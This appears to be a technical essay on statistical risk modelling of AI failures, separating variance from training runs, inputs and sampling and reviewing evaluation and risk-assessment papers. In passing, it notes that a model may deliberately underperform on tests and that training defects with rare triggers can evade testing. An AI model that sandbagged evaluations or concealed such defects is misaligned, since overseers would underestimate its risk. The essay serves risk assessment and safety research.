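q(w, x, e) = E_s[F], for one model on one task under given conditions

p(w) = E_{x,e}[q], for one model over all its tasks

P = E_w[p(w)], over all the models that training might have produced.

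Before training, the outer layer describes chance. Afterwards, it describes the shop's doubt about the model it has, but the arithmetic is the same.

Since F is either 0 or 1, its variance for a single task is P(1 − P). The law of total variance splits this into one part for each layer:

P(1 − P) = Var(p(w)) + E[Var(q | w)] + E[q(1 − q)].

The three terms measure how much results vary between models, between tasks for the same model, and between attempts at the same task.

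Suppose that on 2% of refund requests, every model a developer might train fails half the time. One training run in ten also produces a model that always fails on another 10% of requests. The failure rate is therefore 1% for most models and 11% for the rest, with an average of 2%.

If the shop runs n tasks with one model, and the tasks are independent once w is fixed, its observed failure rate has the variance

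Var(p(w)) + (E[Var(q | w)] + E[q(1 − q)])/n.

Only the middle and inner terms shrink as n grows.

| Layer | Variance for one task | Share for one task | Share for the failure rate over 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 0.0009 | 4.6% | 99.8% |
| Inputs | 0.0137 | 69.9% | 0.15% |
| Sampling | 0.0050 | 25.5% | 0.06% |

Although the training run matters little for the next customer, it almost entirely determines whether the shop has a good or a bad year.

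### Three systems that fail once in 10,000 tasks

Consider three systems with the same average failure probability of 0.0001 per task.

- The sampling system fails on one attempt in 10,000, whatever the input.
- The input system never samples. It always fails on certain inputs, which make up 0.01% of the demand profile, and each task is a fresh draw from that profile.
- The defect system has a 1% chance of having received a defect in training. With the defect, it always fails on certain inputs that make up 1% of the profile. Without it, it never fails.

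Each system then handles 10,000 tasks. The sampling and input systems each have about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of completing them all without a failure, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. For the defect system, this chance is 1%, because the defect is absent in the other 99% of cases.

| Over 10,000 tasks | Sampling system | Input system | Defect system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
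| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 63% | 1% |
| Average number of failures, if there are any | 1.6 | 1.6 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| After one failure, chance of failing on the next new task | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| After one failure, chance of failing again on the same task | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

The expected cost is the same for all three systems, but to have a 99.5% chance of covering its losses, the shop needs to set aside money for four failures with the sampling or input system and for 100 with the defect system.

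The difference grows when many shops use the same model. If 100 shops each run 10,000 tasks on the sampling system, about 63 will have at least one failure. With the defect system, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all will.

### Simulating doubt and chance separately

Real systems combine these cases, and the formulas soon become unwieldy. Analysts can use a simulation with two loops instead.

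1. The outer loop draws one possible model from the analyst's beliefs about w.
2. The inner loop keeps that model fixed and simulates a full period of use, with new inputs, serving conditions and sampling draws for each task. It counts the failures.
3. The inner loop repeats the whole period many times for the same model, to find how much the count varies by chance.
4. The outer loop draws another possible model and starts again.

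The result is a separate distribution of failure counts for each possible model. For the defect system, about 99% of the simulated models never fail. The others fail about 100 times each, usually between 80 and 120.

If the simulation mistakenly draws a new model for every task, each task fails independently with probability 0.0001, and the estimated chance of at least one failure is 63% instead of 1%. The average number of failures is still one, so checking the average won't reveal the mistake.

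*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's 1996 scale of increasingly detailed risk analyses. At level 4, an analyst draws one curve showing the probability that harm exceeds each possible amount, which mixes chance with missing knowledge. At level 5, the analyst draws a family of curves, and the distance between them shows how uncertain the estimate is. A two-loop simulation can produce such a family, with one curve for each possible model. Learning more about the model could change the forecast a great deal if the curves lie far apart. If they lie close together, most of the remaining uncertainty is chance, which further study of the model won't remove.

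### Which remedy works against which source

A model may always get an input wrong because of its particular training run, or because the input is difficult for nearly every network. The risk model needs separate rows for these two cases, because a differently trained model helps only in the first.

| Cause of the failure | Retry | Second copy of the model | Differently trained model | More test inputs | More samples per input |
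|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling draw | Often works | Works like a retry | Works about as well as a retry | Measure the average rate | Show which inputs are risky |
| Serving conditions | Works if conditions have changed | Works if its server has a different load | May work, because its near-ties occur elsewhere | Help if run under realistic load | Help if spread over different loads |
| Defect from one training run | No effect | No effect | Usually works | Find the defect if they include its triggers | Add little |
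| Input difficult for nearly every network | No effect | No effect | Rarely works | Find such inputs | Add little |

A retry or a second model helps only if something reveals the failure, such as a check on the result or a disagreement between two answers.

Suppose the shop runs two separately trained versions of the defect system and sends every disagreement to an employee. A wrong refund then gets through only if both versions make the same mistake. If each training run has an independent 1% chance of the defect, and the defect always affects the same inputs, a wrong refund gets through on one task in a million instead of one in 10,000. If the defect comes from the shared training data, both versions have it, and adding the second doesn't reduce the rate of wrong refunds.

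The source of failure also determines how testers should spend their time. The table compares two ways to use 10,000 test runs. Its figures for the defect system are for the case where the defect is present.

| System | Chance of seeing a failure with 10,000 inputs, once each | With 100 inputs, 100 times each |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling system | 63% | 63% |
| Input system | 63% | 1% |
| Defect system, with the defect | Nearly 100% | 63% |

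Testers who don't know the source of randomness should therefore prefer new inputs if testing them takes no more resources than repeating old ones. A few repeats are still useful for checking whether a failure recurs.

### Failures that arrive in clusters

The 63% figure for the input system assumes that every task has a new input. Suppose instead that the 10,000 tasks are 500 different requests, each sent by 20 customers in identical form. The chance of at least one failure falls to 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%, but each failing request now produces 20 wrong answers, so the expected number of failures is still one. The sampling system's forecast does not change, because each customer's answer has its own sampling draw.

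Server load can have a similar effect. Suppose a server is overloaded in one hour out of 1,000, and the system fails on 10% of tasks during those hours and never otherwise. At 100 tasks an hour, 10,000 tasks take 100 hours. The average failure rate is again 0.0001, but the chance of at least one failure is 9.5%, and an overloaded hour produces about ten failures. The 9.5% assumes that overloads in different hours are independent. If an overload usually lasts all day, the clusters of failures will be rarer and larger.

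Statisticians describe clustering by the correlation ρ between two results in the same group. With groups of m tasks, the variance of the number of failures is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be if the tasks were independent. For the identical requests, ρ is 1 and m is 20, so the variance is 20 times as large. For the overloaded server, ρ is about 0.1 and m is 100, so it is about 11 times as large.

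Clusters also make test results less precise than they appear. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. For one Anthropic model, treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while the correct figure was 1.34. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the correct standard error was about twice the figure that assumes independence.

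A fault can also affect many agents at once. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how banks increasingly let employees build agents on a shared internal platform. If the platform gives its agents access to too much data, every agent has the same fault, and separate assessments may all miss it. The paper therefore proposes assessing the platform itself and, if the platform fails, withdrawing the approval of every agent that depends on it. In a risk model, the platform's settings belong in the outer layer with the weights, because one draw affects many tasks.

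### Estimating the layers from test results

Miller splits the variance of a test score into V_question, which comes from differences between questions, and V_response, which comes from differences between answers to the same question. The formula for tasks and attempts has the same two parts. V_question corresponds to the middle layer and V_response to the inner layer, and repeated answers reduce only the contribution of V_response.

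In Miller's example, the chance of success is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so V_question is 1/12 and V_response is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question reduces the variance of the score by a third, four answers reduce it by half, and unlimited answers would reduce it by only two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance with the same number of runs as sampling two answers per question.

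Testers can remove V_response without any repeats if the answer is a single token, such as A or B, because they can read its probability directly from the model and use that as the score. This doesn't work when the model reasons at length before it answers.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make scores more stable. In a true-or-false test with the same spread of probabilities, a model at temperature zero always picks the more likely answer, so it is certain to get each question either right or wrong. V_response falls from 1/6 to 0, but V_question rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one answer per question stays the same, and sampling more answers to each question can no longer reduce it. The average score can also shift. If the probability of the right answer is spread evenly between one third and 1, accuracy rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero.

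Wang (2025) observed this shift between layers in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. At a temperature of 0.2, most of the variance came from differences between questions, while at 0.8 most came from differences between answers to the same question. The total variance was similar at both temperatures.

Wang mainly studies comparisons between two models that answer the same questions. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels the difficulty common to both. Most of the remaining variation is between answers to the same question, which testers can average out. One comparison used 500 programming tasks and two versions of a model that differed only in their later training. Differences between questions contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as variation between answers, so averaging 36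 answers per task would cut the standard error to about a quarter. On HumanEval, the set of 164 problems from the Codex evaluation, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between two and four.

A paired comparison of two models can find no variation between questions even when every failure is repeatable, so its result does not show that sampling causes most failures in use. Suppose two models always fail on the same 20% of questions and otherwise always succeed. Subtracting one model's score from the other's gives zero on every question, which removes the variation between questions. That variation remains for anyone who uses only one of the models.

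### Why the outer layer is hard to measure

Testers can measure sampling variation efficiently because luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-question test in which a coin toss decided every answer. Testers could estimate the variance of the overall score by comparing the five overall scores, or by measuring how much the answers to each question vary across the five runs and combining the results. The second method's estimate had a variance about 500 times smaller.

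Wang points out that this shortcut fails for training seeds, because one seed affects the answers to all questions. A test of 10,000 questions therefore provides only one observation of p(w). To estimate Var(p(w)), a developer has to train several networks, compare their overall scores and subtract the variation the test itself adds, as Jordan did for image classifiers.

With five networks, the estimate of the variance has a relative standard error of about 70% (√(2/4)) if the scores follow a bell curve. Rare defects are even harder to measure. If one training run in 100 produces a defect, there is a 95% chance that none of the five runs will produce it.

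Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds. More pairs differed significantly than chance alone would produce on NQ, a test of factual questions, but fewer did on HellaSwag, which asks models to choose a plausible ending for a passage. Developers therefore can't assume that seed variation measured on one test applies to another.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

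A model may show no failures in a test of 1,000 requests but still fail when it later handles a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, use each input's failure probability, q(x), to extrapolate from the test to deployment. A request that gets a safe answer in the test may still have a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful one, and a few requests usually have a much higher chance than the rest.

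The method converts each q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores the share S(ψ) of requests that exceed ψ approximately follows

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies ln q for the worst request by the same factor. Suppose one request in 100 has a q of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 at least 0.1%. The power of ten goes from −4 to −3, so the factor is 0.75.

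| Rarity of the request | Power of ten | q is at least |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| One in 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 2.1% |

From such a forecast, the researchers calculate three measures of risk. One is the highest q among all the requests. Another is the share of requests whose q exceeds a chosen threshold. The third is the chance that at least one of n requests gets a harmful answer when the model answers each of them once:

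1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

This chance can be high even if no single request is especially risky. For example, 100,000 requests, each with a q of 0.001%, have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and checked them against larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest q among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the highest q in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

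The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The result depends on only ten scores, so one unusual request in the test can change it considerably.

A small q is also hard to measure. If q is 0.1%, a hundred sampled answers will usually include no harmful one. In most experiments, the researchers therefore calculated the probability of one specific harmful text from the model's token probabilities. This leaves out the many other ways to express the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per request. Their forecasts of whether the highest q would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

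The method assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model's answers. The method could also miss a defect with a rare trigger. If a model behaves normally except on one request in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably show no sign of the defect, and the fitted line will describe only the model's normal behaviour.

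The forecast also covers only the middle and inner layers, because all the measurements come from one set of weights. When Chang and colleagues repeated pretraining, the most effective jailbreak method often changed, so a developer would need new measurements after retraining.

### Published risk models for AI

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the organisation SaferAI has applied to cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Experts estimate these values for attacks without AI, then for attacks that use increasingly capable AI models.

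The simulation by Murray and colleagues has a single loop. Each round draws a value for every quantity from the experts' beliefs, then calculates the result with no further randomness. If a round draws 20 attempts with a 5% chance of success each, it counts one expected success, although a real year could easily have none or three. Murray and colleagues state that all the randomness in the simulation represents missing knowledge. They list a second loop that simulates chance as a possible extension, which they left out to keep the model simple.

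This approach would distinguish the defect system from the other two. It would give exactly one expected failure for the sampling system, and either zero or about 100 for the defect system. It would not show that the sampling system has a 37% chance of no failures. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and recommend modelling such events separately.

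The risk model accounts for randomness in the AI model's sampling only through a threshold. Experts estimate an attacker's chances given the hardest task that the AI model solves more than nine times out of ten. An AI model that solves a harder task half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. An attacker who can recognise a success might therefore do better than the experts estimate, unless their estimates allow for retries.

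The method does represent some shared causes. If an attacker's skill affects several steps of an attack, those steps depend on one common factor in the risk model. Each round also takes all its values from one expert, so that person's optimism or pessimism affects the whole calculation. But the published version leaves out the possibility that tests understate an AI model's abilities, either because they fail to bring them out fully or because the model deliberately performs badly. Every estimate based on those tests would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh all the other factors once analysts include it.

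Touzet and colleagues, also at SaferAI, warn against treating attacks as independent trials with a constant chance of success, because an attacker whose first 100 phishing messages fail will change the next one. They suggest using copulas for agents that tend to fail together. These functions let an analyst set the probability of each failure separately from how strongly the failures are linked.

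Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from methods used in the nuclear and aerospace industries. They argue that engineers can't calculate an AI model's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, because no one can divide a neural network into parts with known rates. The model's behaviour may also change after fine-tuning or a new release, so they describe the risk as a "time-varying failure surface". In a layered risk model, each release is a new draw of w.

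Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose broad probability ranges, each covering roughly a factor of ten, rather than precise values. This suits the weak evidence about rare events. However, the sampling, input and defect systems would all fall into the same range if an assessor classified them by average failures per task, so assessors would also need to record whether the failures share a cause.

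### Objections to borrowing hardware methods

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that some common techniques for assessing hardware don't suit AI. Those techniques assume that parts fail at random, at rates that engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, because they come from the design, and only changing the design removes them. A calculation based on random breakdowns therefore does little to uncover design flaws.

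This criticism is correct about redundancy, because two copies of the input system would fail on the same inputs. But Khlaaf also considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. Littlewood's distinction between the fault mechanism and the failure process resolves this objection if testers know the demand profile.

For general-purpose AI, they often don't. Khlaaf argues that the failures of machine learning models are too novel and variable for engineers to quantify the way they have quantified failures of industrial control systems. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues show that some of these failures can be quantified for one model and one known source of requests, but they don't provide a failure rate for every possible use.

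For the outer layer, Khlaaf also argues that software standards rely partly on careful design to reduce the probability of failure, but the design of a machine learning model determines only how it learns, not what it learns. The experiments with training seeds support this, since networks trained with the same recipe can follow different rules.

She proposes defining an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. The shop could similarly restrict its agent to domestic orders below a certain value and send everything else to an employee. Testers could then sample from a much narrower demand profile.

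Hsu and colleagues include such a domain in their proposed reliability profiles for financial agents. Each profile covers one agent with a particular model version, tools and permissions. They want testers to run tasks repeatedly and report accuracy, consistency and rule-breaking separately. The assurance lapses when the agent operates outside its domain, and a model update can also void it, because testers evaluated the agent with different weights.
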